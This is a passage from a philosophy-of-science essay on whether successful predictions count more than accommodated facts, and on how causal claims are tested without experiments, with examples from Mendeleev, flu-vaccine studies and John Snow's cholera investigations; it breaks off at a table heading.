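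Marc Lange altered Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. A person who has watched them and expects the pattern to continue then seems about as trustworthy as one who foresaw them. Maher's sequence is irregular, so it looks like an arbitrary list, in which the first 99 items tell us nothing about the next. If someone predicts such a list correctly, we infer that something we haven't noticed connects the items, but in the alternating sequence we can already see a connection. Lange concluded that what matters is whether the parts of a hypothesis belong together, so that evidence for one supports the others. He thought that scientists who build a hypothesis to fit known facts are more likely to end up with an arbitrary list.

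Maher's real example was the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged 62 chemical elements in a table with gaps, and described in detail three undiscovered elements that would fill some of them. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. But chemists soon discovered gallium and then scandium, both much as Mendeleev had described, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third element. Maher argued that going from 62 elements to 64 adds too little evidence to explain the change of attitude, so chemists must have given extra weight to the predictions.

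Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, accepts Maher's conclusion about the coin but not about chemistry. We have no idea how the coin-caller predicted the tosses, so the calls are our only evidence of a method. But chemists could read Mendeleev's table, which implied that an element like gallium existed, and no rival theory gave a reason to expect one. The discovery would therefore have been strong evidence even if it had come before the table. Howson also points out that if enough computers print different sequences of 99 tosses, one of them is certain to be right, and we would be foolish to trust its 100th, or to trust forecasters who became famous because, out of thousands, they happened to be right.

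### Fudging and free parameters

Peter Lipton thought accommodation, or explaining a fact already known, was a problem because it tempts scientists to fudge. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight as they burned, some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Scientists making a prediction aren't tempted in this way because they don't yet know the result. One objection is that a careful reader could notice a forced explanation without knowing when its author thought of it. Lipton replied that scientists are imperfect judges of such things, so it helps to know which facts a theory was meant to explain. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds little evidence that fudged theories fool anyone, and quotes journal editors who say the signs are obvious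 and lead reviewers to reject the paper.

Worrall traces the problem with explaining a fact afterwards to the theory, not the theorist. The wave theory of light leaves the wavelength of each colour open, as what physicists call a free parameter. Suppose physicists shine yellow sodium light through two slits 0.1 mm apart and see bright bands 5.9 mm apart on a screen a metre away. The wavelength must then be 0.1 × 5.9 / 1,000 = 0.00059 mm. The spacing of the bands doesn't test the wave theory, because a spacing of 4 mm would have given a wavelength of 0.0004 mm. Worrall calls such support conditional, because we can infer the wavelength from the spacing only if we already have reason to think that light is a wave.

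Once the physicists have fixed the wavelength, they can't adjust it again. If they now use a single slit 0.1 mm wide, the theory implies dark bands 5.9 mm to each side of the centre. Bands anywhere else would count against the theory, so finding them at 5.9 mm supports it unconditionally.

Howson showed that ordinary probability theory already accounts for this. Suppose a hypothesis H implies a result E, while its rival G has a free parameter and could have fitted E or any of the alternatives. H and G each start with a probability of 0.1, and the probability of E is 0.2, whether or not G is true. When E occurs,

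P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

The probability of G stays at 0.1, because E was equally likely whether G was true or false. E rules out every version of G except the one whose parameter fits it, so the probability of that version rises from 0.02 to 0.1, but it can't exceed the probability of G itself. H therefore ends up 1 / P(E) = 5 times as probable as the fitted version of G, regardless of when anyone learned E. This factor is larger when E is more surprising, but H can still end up less probable than its rival if it starts out much less probable. If H had begun at 0.05 and G at 0.6, they would finish at 0.25 and 0.6.

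### Severe tests

Some philosophers went further and held that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it at all. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Deborah Mayo gave a simple counterexample. Suppose the five students in a class score 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 on a test, and their teacher concludes from these scores that the class average is 1,200. The teacher built this hypothesis entirely from the scores, yet the scores prove it.

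Mayo traces the mistake to an ambiguity. The teacher was certain to reach a hypothesis that fitted the scores, *whatever the scores were*, but this doesn't mean the hypothesis would have fitted them *whether or not it was true*. An average of 1,250, for example, would not have fitted. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and by this standard the teacher's hypothesis passed as severe a test as possible.

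Other hypotheses built from data fail Mayo's standard. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of children's early training, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Suppose the researchers checked 200 such pairs and none was related. As with the many equations in the asbestos study, some would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. If the researchers picked the strongest and declared that early weaning causes nail-biting, their method would have been almost certain to produce some such claim even if all of them were false. But another team that predicted that one correlation and looked for it among new children would have only a 5% chance of finding it by luck. Mayo and Spanos, in *Introduction and Background*, state the general principle that data are poor evidence for a hypothesis if they came from a procedure with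 little or no ability to find flaws in the hypothesis.

Critics have objected that Mayo judges one hypothesis in the case of the class but a whole search in the case of the children. She replies that a single idea covers both. In each case, we can ask how often the procedure would lead someone to accept a false hypothesis. The teacher's procedure never would, if the sums are right, but the search through 200 pairs very often would.

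The same question helps in judging excuses for unwelcome results. In 1919 one set of photographs from the eclipse expedition to Brazil disagreed with Einstein's figure. The astronomers discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. Mayo argues that the evidence had severely tested the hypothesis of damage, although discarding the photographs looks like the kind of rescue that Popper distrusted. Robert Hudson questions whether the astronomers had good enough evidence of the damage. Both judge the excuse by that evidence, and neither holds that it must fail merely because it came after the result.

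### Overfitting

When measurements contain errors, a hypothesis can fit them too closely. Suppose a plant grows exactly 2 cm a week, and a gardener measures it with errors of up to 1 cm. The gardener fits two formulas to the first five readings. One is the best-fitting straight line, 0.6 + 1.8 × week. The other is a curve that includes the square and the cube of the week and passes exactly through every reading.

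| Week | True height (cm) | Reading (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | none yet | 11.4 | 3 |
| 7 | 14 | none yet | 13.2 | −12 |

The curve fits the readings perfectly because the gardener has fitted it to the errors as well as the growth. Statisticians call this overfitting, and two more readings would reveal it.

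In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober base their case for prediction on the danger of overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case.

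If we can read both theories, we can check for overfitting directly. A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve of that type, and subtracts the number of adjustable quantities. The straight line has two and the gardener's curve has four. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the line scores −3.8 and the curve −4, omitting a constant shared by both. The line scores only slightly better because there are just five readings. The gardener has a better reason to reject the curve, because plants can't have a negative height. Either reason lets us reject the curve without knowing which readings the gardener saw first. Hitchcock and Sober add that if Annie guards against overfitting, she may even do better than Penny, because she uses more data.

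Douglas and Magnus think this concedes too much, since scientists are often unsure whether the assumptions behind such formulas hold. Counting adjustable quantities is also an imperfect guide. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that some models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well. Fatollahi's *Predictivism and model selection* (2023) nonetheless defends a very strong form of predictivism, using the idea that support falls as adjustable quantities increase. But anybody can count the adjustable quantities in a hypothesis without knowing when its author thought of it, so the argument seems to favour Worrall's view over Whewell's.

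### Do predictions have problems of their own?

Syrjänen grants that overfitting, fudging and hunting for correlations are real problems, but denies that they give scientists a general reason to prefer predictions. Suppose well-established geology suggests that some underground event makes earthquakes more likely. One researcher starts from the geology, predicts that worldwide records will show the connection, and finds that they do. Another notices the connection in the records and then finds that the geology explains it. They have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust the first researcher's conclusion more.

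Syrjänen argues that when data are noisy, taking more measurements often protects against overfitting as well as making a prediction does. One researcher might fit a model to 200 cases and use it to predict another 200, while a second fits a model to all 400. If both used sound methods and the models are equally simple, the second researcher's model has no obvious disadvantage.

People who make predictions also want them to come true. They can drop inconvenient cases, try several statistical tests, or stop collecting data as soon as the result looks good. In one survey of social and personality psychologists, 58% admitted that they had at least once dropped data after seeing how this affected the result. Another team calculated that stopping early can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to about 20%. In a simulation by Kevin Murphy and Herman Aguinis, the true size of an effect was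 0.20. When 40% of researchers chose the best of ten results, using samples of 100, the average published effect rose to about 0.26, whether they were trying to confirm a prediction or looking for something to explain. In the most extreme case, where 80% of researchers looked for something to explain and could draw on results from an entire field, the average rose to 0.42, compared with 0.32 for those trying to confirm a prediction.

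Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because nobody can have tampered with data to fit a hypothesis that nobody had yet thought of. Dellsén doesn't deny that prediction also has advantages, and thinks a healthy science would include people who do each. Syrjänen reports that fabrication is probably rare, at under 2% of studies, so Dellsén's argument is more persuasive when it also covers milder ways of making data look better.

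Publication can make successful predictions look better than they are. By one estimate, 9% of the hypotheses that social psychologists test are true, or 90 in every 1,000. If studies detect 80% of true effects, 72 of these will pass. About 46 of the 910 false ones (5%) will also pass by chance. Almost four in ten successful predictions would then be false, and readers who never see the failures couldn't tell. When a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, the more surprising results were among the least likely to hold up. Hypotheses are often surprising because they are improbable to begin with, whereas Whewell thought that surprise made chance an unlikely explanation. Howson's calculation allows for this improbability by including the starting probabilities.

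### Which version survives?

The idea that prediction is valuable in itself has the weakest case. It implies that two people with the same hypothesis and evidence should believe the hypothesis to different degrees because of what its author happened to know. The philosopher Roger White has tried to defend the idea by pointing out that nobody knows exactly how reliable their own standards of reasoning are, so even a fully informed scientist can take a successful prediction as a sign that those standards work. This is plausible, but it makes prediction valuable as evidence of reliability rather than in itself.

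The case for prediction is stronger if we treat it as a sign of a severe test. People who read a study seldom know how many hypotheses the researchers tried, how freely they adjusted them, or which data they left out. If the researchers committed themselves in advance, reported every result and correctly predicted something surprising, readers can rule out many of the ways in which a false hypothesis might have passed. A fact that everyone already knew can be just as good a test if, like the backward motion of the planets, it follows from the hypothesis without adjustment. Syrjänen is right that the advantage of prediction depends on circumstances and can disappear once readers have all the relevant information. But the evidence that researchers who predict facts and those who explain them afterwards behave about equally badly comes mainly from psychology and management research, and may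 not apply to other fields.

Even a severe test may rule out only some of the alternatives. Syrjänen describes a nineteenth-century theory, studied by the historian and philosopher Dana Tulodziecki, that rotting matter released something into the air that caused diseases such as cholera. Its supporters derived a law relating cholera deaths to the height of the ground, and it held every time they checked it, district by district, in London and in other cities. Luck could hardly have produced so many successes, and low-lying districts really did have more deaths. But cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and the low-lying parts of London also tended to have the dirtiest water.

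## Which predictions test a cause rather than a correlation?

The law relating cholera deaths to the height of the ground predicted well where people would die, but it was a poor guide to preventing those deaths. If a city had moved families uphill and kept giving them dirty water, most of the predicted drop in deaths would not have happened.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the only relevant way to test a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. He was defending economists who assume that firms work out exactly how to make the most profit, which real firms don't do. He wrote that someone could predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf had chosen the spot with the most sunlight. Leaves don't choose where they grow, but the prediction is about right, and Friedman thought that was enough.

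Accurate forecasts are not enough for someone who means to act on them, which was Freedman's complaint about Yule's equation. In story B, where the vitamin pill is useless, an insurer who forecasts that 60% of takers and 30% of non-takers will be healthy will be right year after year. Now suppose the government offers free pills, and the number of takers without the careful habit rises from 100 to 400, while the 400 takers with the habit continue as before. By the insurer's rule, 0.6 × 800 + 0.3 × 200 = 540 people in a thousand should be healthy. In fact 450 are, the same as before, and the rate is now 45% among both takers and non-takers.

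An effect can be used to predict its cause. In *Causal models and evidential pluralism in econometrics*, Moneta and Russo discuss how household spending on a good varies with income. A statistician can fit an equation that predicts spending from income or one that predicts income from spending, and both may predict well. A shopkeeper could therefore guess a customer's income from the bill, but buying more food would not raise that income. Moneta and Russo argue that choosing between the two causal readings requires knowledge from outside the equation, including knowledge of mechanisms.

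Friedman might have accepted much of this. He wrote in the same essay that policy advice rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another, and he wanted economists to judge a theory by its predictions about the things it was meant to explain. A theory meant to guide policy should then be judged by its predictions about what happens when policy changes. These are often the hardest predictions to check, so researchers have looked for others that would probably fail if the relationship were only a correlation.

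### Forecasts in time

Causes come before their effects, so one idea is to ask whether the past of one thing helps to predict the future of another. The economist Clive Granger made this precise in 1969. Let X and Y be two quantities that somebody records every month, and let t stand for the month. The investigator fits the equation

Y_t = a + b₁Y_{t−1} + b₂Y_{t−2} + c₁X_{t−1} + c₂X_{t−2} + e_t,

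where e_t is the error, and then fits it again without the two X terms. If the X terms shrink the errors by more than chance would, X "Granger-causes" Y.

Checking whether past values of X improve a prediction of Y made from Y's own past is a better test than checking whether X and Y are correlated. Two things that both grow steadily, such as a country's spending on pets and its number of lawyers, will be strongly correlated over the years, but each is easy to predict from its own past, so the other adds little. The test can also expose some cases of reversed causation. If Y drives X after a delay and X does not affect Y, past values of X won't improve the prediction of Y.

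A common cause can still produce a positive result. Air pressure drops on Monday, the barometer falls the same day, and the storm arrives on Tuesday. Monday's barometer reading improves the forecast for Tuesday, so the barometer Granger-causes the storm. If the investigator adds a separate record of air pressure to the equation, the barometer reading no longer improves the forecast. Granger's definition dealt with this by requiring that the forecast already use all the information in the universe up to that time, apart from the proposed cause, but actual studies use only a handful of variables.

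Friedman and Anna Schwartz held that changes in the quantity of money were a main cause of booms and recessions, and they pointed out that money tended to turn before income did. In 1970 James Tobin replied with a model economy in which money also turned first but had no influence on income. Christopher Sims applied a version of Granger's test to American data in 1972 and found that money helped to predict income, while income did not help to predict money. When he added interest rates to the analysis in 1980, most of money's apparent influence on postwar output disappeared. His 1972 result was correct as a statement about forecasting, but it had not ruled out a rival explanation.

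People's expectations cause a similar problem. Morning umbrella sales may help predict afternoon rain because the buyers have heard the weather forecast. The test can also miss real causes, such as the fuel that heats a room when a thermostat keeps the temperature steady. In 1988 Walter Thurman and Mark Fisher applied the test to about fifty years of American farm figures and reported that eggs Granger-cause chickens but chickens do not Granger-cause eggs, even though hens lay the eggs.

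### Relations that survive a change

The forecasts of the insurer and the barometer-watcher lack invariance, so they fail once somebody changes how people or needles behave. Economists have discussed invariance since the 1940s. Trygve Haavelmo, who called it autonomy, gave the example of a driver on a flat, dry road who measures how a car's top speed depends on how far the pedal is pressed. The driver could use the resulting curve to choose a speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works. The curve may break down as soon as any part of the engine changes, while the laws that govern the engine's parts would still hold.

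In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the large equation systems that governments then used for economic forecasting were like the pedal curve, because people change how they behave when policy changes. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds their expectations. For years inflation has fluctuated around 2%, so people expect 2%. The records will then fit the equation

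unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

and a government might conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. It might do so briefly. Once people expect 6%, unemployment goes back to 5%, and the country is left with the inflation. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

In this example, unexpected inflation does reduce unemployment. A relation can therefore fail under a new policy even if it was causal, because the policy may have changed another condition the effect depended on. A relation that still holds after a variety of changes is more informative.

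Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding causes. The relation between an outcome and all its direct causes should stay the same in every setting, as long as nothing has interfered with the outcome itself. So the investigator collects data from at least two settings and tests every possible set of measured factors, including the empty set, to see whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all the settings. The investigator rejects a set if the differences are larger than chance would explain. The answer contains only the factors that belong to every set that was not rejected.

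Suppose there are two towns like the one in story B, except that in the second a campaign has raised the share of people with the careful habit from 50% to 80%. In both towns, people with the habit take the pill 80% of the time and people without it 20% of the time.

| Factors in the set | Good health, first town | Good health, second town | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% | No |
| Pill | 60% of takers, 30% of others | 67% of takers, 45% of others | No |
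| Habit | 70% with it, 20% without | 70% with it, 20% without | Yes |
| Pill and habit | 70% with the habit, 20% without, pill or no pill | The same | Yes |

The last two sets survive, and the habit is the only factor they share. The investigator concludes that the habit influences health and makes no claim about the pill.

The method has at most a 5% chance of identifying any false cause, even though with ten factors it tests 1,024 sets at a 5% error rate and many of those tests may be wrong. It identifies a factor as a cause only if the factor belongs to every surviving set. If the set containing exactly the true causes survives its test, no other factor can meet that condition. The method can therefore identify a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects this one set, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not depend on the faithfulness assumption, and the investigator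 does not have to know what the campaign did.

The method often identifies no causes. If both towns are alike, the empty set is not rejected, so no variable can be identified as a cause. If the records contain the pill but not the habit, both remaining sets are rejected, which suggests that something is missing. Peters and colleagues compared the method with several others on simulated data from 100 randomly chosen systems. It identified a false cause in no more than 5% of cases, while the others had error rates of 40% or more in some systems. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, and a method that uses the shape of the variables' distributions was best in 54.

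They also applied the method to yeast. The two settings were 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene, with the activity of 6,170 genes measured in both. To predict the effect of deleting a gene, they left out the strain that lacked it, then checked the prediction against that strain. They counted a prediction as correct if the target gene's activity fell among the lowest or highest 1% of values seen in ordinary yeast. About 9% of all pairs of genes meet that standard. Six of the method's eight predictions were correct. The chance of getting at least six right with eight independent guesses would have been about one in 70,000. Of the eight strongest predictions from the earlier method of Maathuis and colleagues, two were correct.

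This is impressive evidence that the few causes the method identifies are usually real. But the method misses most causes, since hundreds of thousands of pairs in those data met the standard. When the researchers relaxed a requirement on how well the equations fit, the method made 21 predictions, and only nine were correct.

In many subjects no strains are available for checking. Peters and colleagues also studied 4,739 American pupils, divided by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. They concluded that a pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree influence the pupil's chance of getting a degree. That is plausible, but they had no way to verify it. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) argues more generally that analysts often can't tell from their data whether to trust the output of such a procedure.

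The method excludes confounders that behave differently in the different settings. It can go wrong if the settings differ only in whom the investigator sampled. Suppose the habit is unrecorded and the second group consists of customers of a health shop, 80% of whom take the pill. If the shop's takers and non-takers are typical of takers and non-takers elsewhere, 60% and 30% of them will be healthy, just as in the first town. Overall, 54% of the shop's customers are healthy, compared with 45% in the town. The investigator rejects the empty set of causes because the overall rates differ, accepts the pill because the rates among takers and non-takers match, and wrongly concludes that the pill improves health. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the way the investigator divides the data is unrelated to any hidden factor. An investigator can defend that assumption only by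 knowing how the settings came to differ.

### Forecasting a policy that nobody has tried

Economists responded to the Lucas critique by building structural models rather than fitting equations to past behaviour. They specify what people want and can afford, estimate the unknown quantities from data, and calculate what people would choose under a new policy. These models need many assumptions, and their builders often revise them until they fit, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence that a model is right. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used a randomised experiment to test whether such a model could predict the effects of an intervention it had not been fitted to.

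The experiment concerned PROGRESA, a programme that began in Mexico in 1997 and paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. Together with some other aid, the payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as a comparison. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data from the comparison villages and to data collected in the other 320 before the payments began, so no family in their data had received a subsidy.

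They could still predict the effect of a subsidy because children who go to school give up wages. In the simplest version, a family earns 100 pesos and its son could earn 40. If the government offers 15 pesos for sending him to school, the family chooses between 115 pesos with the son at school and 140 with him at work. A family that earns 115 pesos and whose son could earn 25 faces the same choice without a subsidy. An economist can therefore work out how families would respond to a payment by observing how attendance varies with parents' income and children's wages. This assumes that the two families feel the same about school, and that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso their child earned. The full model also included decisions about having children, random changes in income, and three types of household with different attitudes to schooling.

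For girls aged 12 to 15, Todd and Wolpin's model predicted that payments would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points in the villages that later received them. The experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the groups and years compared. The predictions for boys were about as large, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The model also predicted the share of children who would attend school once payments had started to within one point for both sexes. This match makes the model look more accurate than it was, because the samples were small enough for chance to move a measured rate by about three points. The model also tended to put attendance without payments a few points too low, which hid some of the error in its predicted effects. Among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it put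 attendance with payments seven or eight points too high.

In the published version, Wolpin and Todd (2006) concluded that the predicted effects tracked the experimental results. That is a fair description of the results for girls, but it overstates the match for boys. The test was still hard, because many wrong models would have failed it. Suppose child wages had been high mainly in places where parents cared little about school. The researchers would then have mistaken the effect of parents' attitudes for an effect of money and predicted too large a response to the payments, and the experiment would have exposed the error. Something like this may have happened with the boys. Other models could have predicted the same effect for girls, so the accurate prediction doesn't show that parents reason as the model assumes. The researchers also had the experiment's results while they were working,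 and readers have to trust that these didn't influence the design of the model.

A model that passes such a test can be used to compare policies that no experiment has covered. Todd and Wolpin calculated that paying only for grades six and above, with larger payments to keep the total cost the same, would raise the gain in schooling by about a quarter. They also calculated that a grant of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance condition would produce only about a fifth of the original gain, at a much higher cost. The experiment gives less support to these predictions the more the imagined policy differs from the one the government tried. For example, if the programme took so many children out of work that child wages rose by 25%, the gain in boys' schooling would shrink by almost a third.

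Todd and Wolpin cite an earlier test of the same kind. In 1982 a company that had long encouraged staff to stay until 55 and leave before 65 offered a bonus to people over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise used records from before 1982 to forecast how many would accept. A structural model forecast this more accurately than an ordinary statistical equation.

Predictions about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico did much worse. Before it took effect in 1994, several teams used structural models of whole economies to forecast how trade would change. In 2005, Timothy Kehoe compared their forecasts with what happened. One prominent model predicted that Canada's exports would grow by about 4% relative to the size of its economy, but they grew by more than 50% between 1988 and 1999. The forecasts for individual industries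 were also poor.

Kehoe found that much of the growth came from products that the three countries had hardly traded before. The models could only scale up existing trade, so they predicted almost no new trade in these products. They were wrong about how tariffs affect trade, and their good fit to earlier data had not revealed the mistake. The test had no comparison group of similar countries without an agreement, so some of the gap between forecast and outcome may be due to other events, such as the collapse of Mexico's currency at the end of 1994, which made its exports cheaper. Kehoe and two colleagues had earlier checked a similar model of Spain's entry into the European Community in 1986, and it did well only after they allowed for a fall in oil prices and a bad harvest.

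Forecasting the effect of an intervention tests a causal claim directly, but the result is easy to interpret only if researchers know what would have happened without the intervention. In Mexico, researchers learned this from the randomly chosen comparison villages, whereas trade economists had to estimate it.

### "Make your theories elaborate"

Without intervening, investigators can still test several consequences of a causal hypothesis at once. The statistician William Cochran recalled in 1965 that someone once asked Fisher how to get from association to causation in observational studies. Fisher replied, "Make your theories elaborate." This puzzled Cochran, since scientists usually aim for simple theories. Fisher explained that investigators should think of as many different consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can, and plan their studies to test whether each one holds.

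The statistician Paul Rosenbaum illustrates this with a 1982 study by D. E. Morton and colleagues. Morton's team suspected that men who worked with lead at an Oklahoma battery factory were carrying it home on their clothes and skin and poisoning their children. They compared 33 of these children with 33 others of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. The workers' children averaged about 32 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and the others about 16. Lead paint or traffic fumes might explain such a difference if the workers' homes were older or closer to busy roads. But the hypothesis also implied that children would have more lead if their fathers did the jobs with the greatest exposure and, among those fathers, if the men did not wash and change before leaving work. Both predictions were right.

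Old paint in the workers' homes would explain the first result but not the other two, unless the men with the dirtiest jobs also happened to have the most paint. A rival explanation that fits better is that fathers who don't wash at work also keep dirtier homes, where children swallow more dust of every kind. That would explain the result about washing but not why the kind of job mattered, so anyone who rejected the original hypothesis would need a second explanation for that.

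How much the extra predictions add depends on whether a single rival explanation could account for all of them. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is false, each of three results had a one in five chance of occurring anyway. If the results would come from unrelated biases, the chance of all three is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or one in 125. If a single hidden trait would produce all three together, the chance is still one in five. Rosenbaum developed methods for calculating how strong a hidden bias would have to be to explain a whole pattern of results. He found that some extra predictions help less than people assume. For instance, finding bigger effects at bigger doses makes a causal conclusion harder to explain away only in some studies. In story B, the most careful people might take the most vitamins, so health would improve with dose even if the pills did nothing.

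Fisher's advice fits Freedman's view that establishing causes without experiments requires "many convergent lines of evidence". Freedman also warned that no mechanical rules exist for doing this. A computer can count the predictions that came true, but someone has to know about paint, factories and children to judge whether a single rival explanation could account for them.

### Effects that should be absent

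Some of the most useful predictions of a causal hypothesis are that there will be no effect. For example, vitamins shouldn't make people wear seat belts. A comparison that tests such a prediction is called a negative control. Laboratory scientists have long used these controls, such as the bird in the jar of ordinary air.

Observational studies had repeatedly found that elderly people vaccinated against flu were about half as likely to die during the winter as those who were not. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 members of an American health plan aged 65 and over across eight years. During the flu season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when there is no flu, yet in the weeks after vaccination but before flu began to circulate, the relative risk was even lower, at 0.39. After the season it was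 0.74.

The likely explanation is that people close to death seldom go out for a flu injection. The difference would be greatest soon after vaccination and would fade as the frailest people died. A bias that faded steadily from 0.39 to 0.74 would pass through about 0.54 halfway, which is close to the 0.56 that the researchers saw during the season. Because nobody knows exactly how fast the bias faded, these data can't show whether the vaccine prevented any deaths. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the illnesses in people's medical records, the apparent benefit grew in all three periods. An analyst with only the season's figures might have taken this as a sign that the benefit was real.

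Lone Simonsen and colleagues had reached the same suspicion by arithmetic. In 2005 they estimated that flu accounted for fewer than 10% of winter deaths among elderly Americans. If so, even a perfect vaccine could have cut those deaths by no more than about a tenth, so it could not explain a fall of almost half.

Investigators can also use a harmless treatment as the control. In the 1970s American researchers ran a trial of clofibrate, a drug to lower cholesterol, among men who had survived a heart attack. Of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate, 15% died within five years, compared with about 25% of those who took less. An observational study might have credited the drug with this difference. But among the men given dummy pills, 15% of those who took them regularly also died, compared with 28% of the rest. Adjusting for forty other characteristics of the men on dummy pills reduced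 the gap only slightly, to about 16% against 26%. Overall, the clofibrate and dummy-pill groups had almost the same death rate. The men who took their pills regularly differed from the others in some way that the forty characteristics mostly failed to capture, much like the people with the careful habit in story B.

A negative control can reveal bias even when no one has identified the confounder, but it also depends on a causal assumption. Jackson's test works only if the vaccine has no effect on deaths when flu is absent. If vaccines protected people against other infections, part of the early difference might have been real. This is unlikely to explain a fall of 61%, but the assumption may be harder to defend in other cases.

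Finding no association in a negative control is less informative than finding one, because it counts against only those biases that would affect the control as well as the outcome of interest. If vitamin takers wear seat belts no more often than anyone else, they are less likely to be more careful in general, but they might still be richer and eat better, since neither need affect seat belt use. A better control for wealth would be an outcome that depends on wealth but not on vitamins, such as how often people go on holiday. Small studies can also miss a real association. Researchers sometimes run dozens of negative controls to learn how large a method's errors usually are, which is the basis of calibration studies. They still have to judge whether the controls are open to the same biases as the effect they want to measure.

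## How have causal claims been settled without randomised experiments?

Doctors accept that sewage in drinking water spreads cholera and that smoking causes lung cancer, though nobody ran a trial that randomly assigned people to drink the water or to smoke. Both conclusions drew on well-designed comparisons, successful predictions, statistical arguments and, eventually, knowledge of the mechanism, but these didn't all matter equally. Climate scientists have used a volcanic eruption to test causal claims. Several kinds of evidence can also agree on a wrong conclusion, as they did about the nutrient beta-carotene.

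### Cholera around Broad Street

In the 1840s most British doctors thought that cholera spread through foul air. In 1849 John Snow, a London doctor, published the hypothesis that people caught it by swallowing traces of earlier victims' excretions. This fit the fact that the disease attacks the gut first, whereas an inhaled poison ought to make the whole body ill. It also explained why, as Snow recalled in *Cholera and the Water Supply* (1856), friends who visited a patient's home often caught the disease, while doctors who washed their hands and ate nothing there escaped.

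If the excretions got into a well, many people should fall ill at once. At the end of August 1854, cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho. Frerichs (2007), in *The Ghost Map*, quotes Snow's count of more than 500 fatal attacks within 250 yards in ten days. Snow suspected the street pump. Most of the first victims had lived near it, but something in the local air could also have made them ill, so he examined the exceptions. Ten of the dead had lived nearer to another pump. In his account, given in Fine Books Magazine's *Maps in the Time of Cholera*, Snow traced eight of them to the Broad Street pump. Five came from families who preferred the pump's water, and three were children who went to school nearby.

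Other exceptions separated the effects of water and air more clearly. A workhouse near the pump had its own well, and 5 of its 535 inmates died. At the death rate of the surrounding streets, more than 100 would have. A nearby brewery also had a well, and its men drank beer. None of them died. A widow in Hampstead, by contrast, breathed different air but drank the same water. She had once lived in Broad Street and liked its water so much that a cart brought her a bottle every day. She died, as did a niece who had visited her and gone home to Islington. Neither Hampstead nor Islington had cholera at the time.

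The famous removal of the pump handle is weak evidence because the outbreak was already waning by then, as Inferential Thinking's *Observation and Visualization* points out. A parish inquiry produced better evidence by finding the probable first case and a cesspool beside the well (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998). Snow added that the cesspool had leaked into the well for months while hundreds of people drank the water, with only a few scattered cases. Ordinary filth in the water had therefore not been enough to cause an outbreak. Then somebody who used the privy above the cesspool caught cholera, and within two or three days more than 500 people were ill.

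### Two water companies

William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, had discovered the law relating cholera deaths to the height of the ground. According to *Historiographical Unpacking*, he knew that a decisive test of water's effect would need two groups who lived at the same level, had the same space, income and work, and differed only in the water they drank. He doubted that London had such groups, since the poorest people generally had the worst water.

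John Snow tested whether contaminated water spread cholera by comparing the customers of two water companies south of the Thames. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company had competed there, and in many streets their pipes ran side by side. During the 1849 epidemic, both companies drew water full of sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, out of reach of the city's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall left its intake where it was. Nobody had arranged this to study cholera, which makes it a natural experiment. Snow planned his inquiry in the winter of 1853–54, months before the disease returned in July, so the results could have contradicted his hypothesis.

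Snow then visited the homes of the dead to learn who supplied their water. Many residents didn't know, so he tested samples of their water with silver nitrate, which reveals salt. Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much salt as Lambeth water. His *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) gave these results for the first seven weeks.

| Water supply | Cholera deaths | Houses | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
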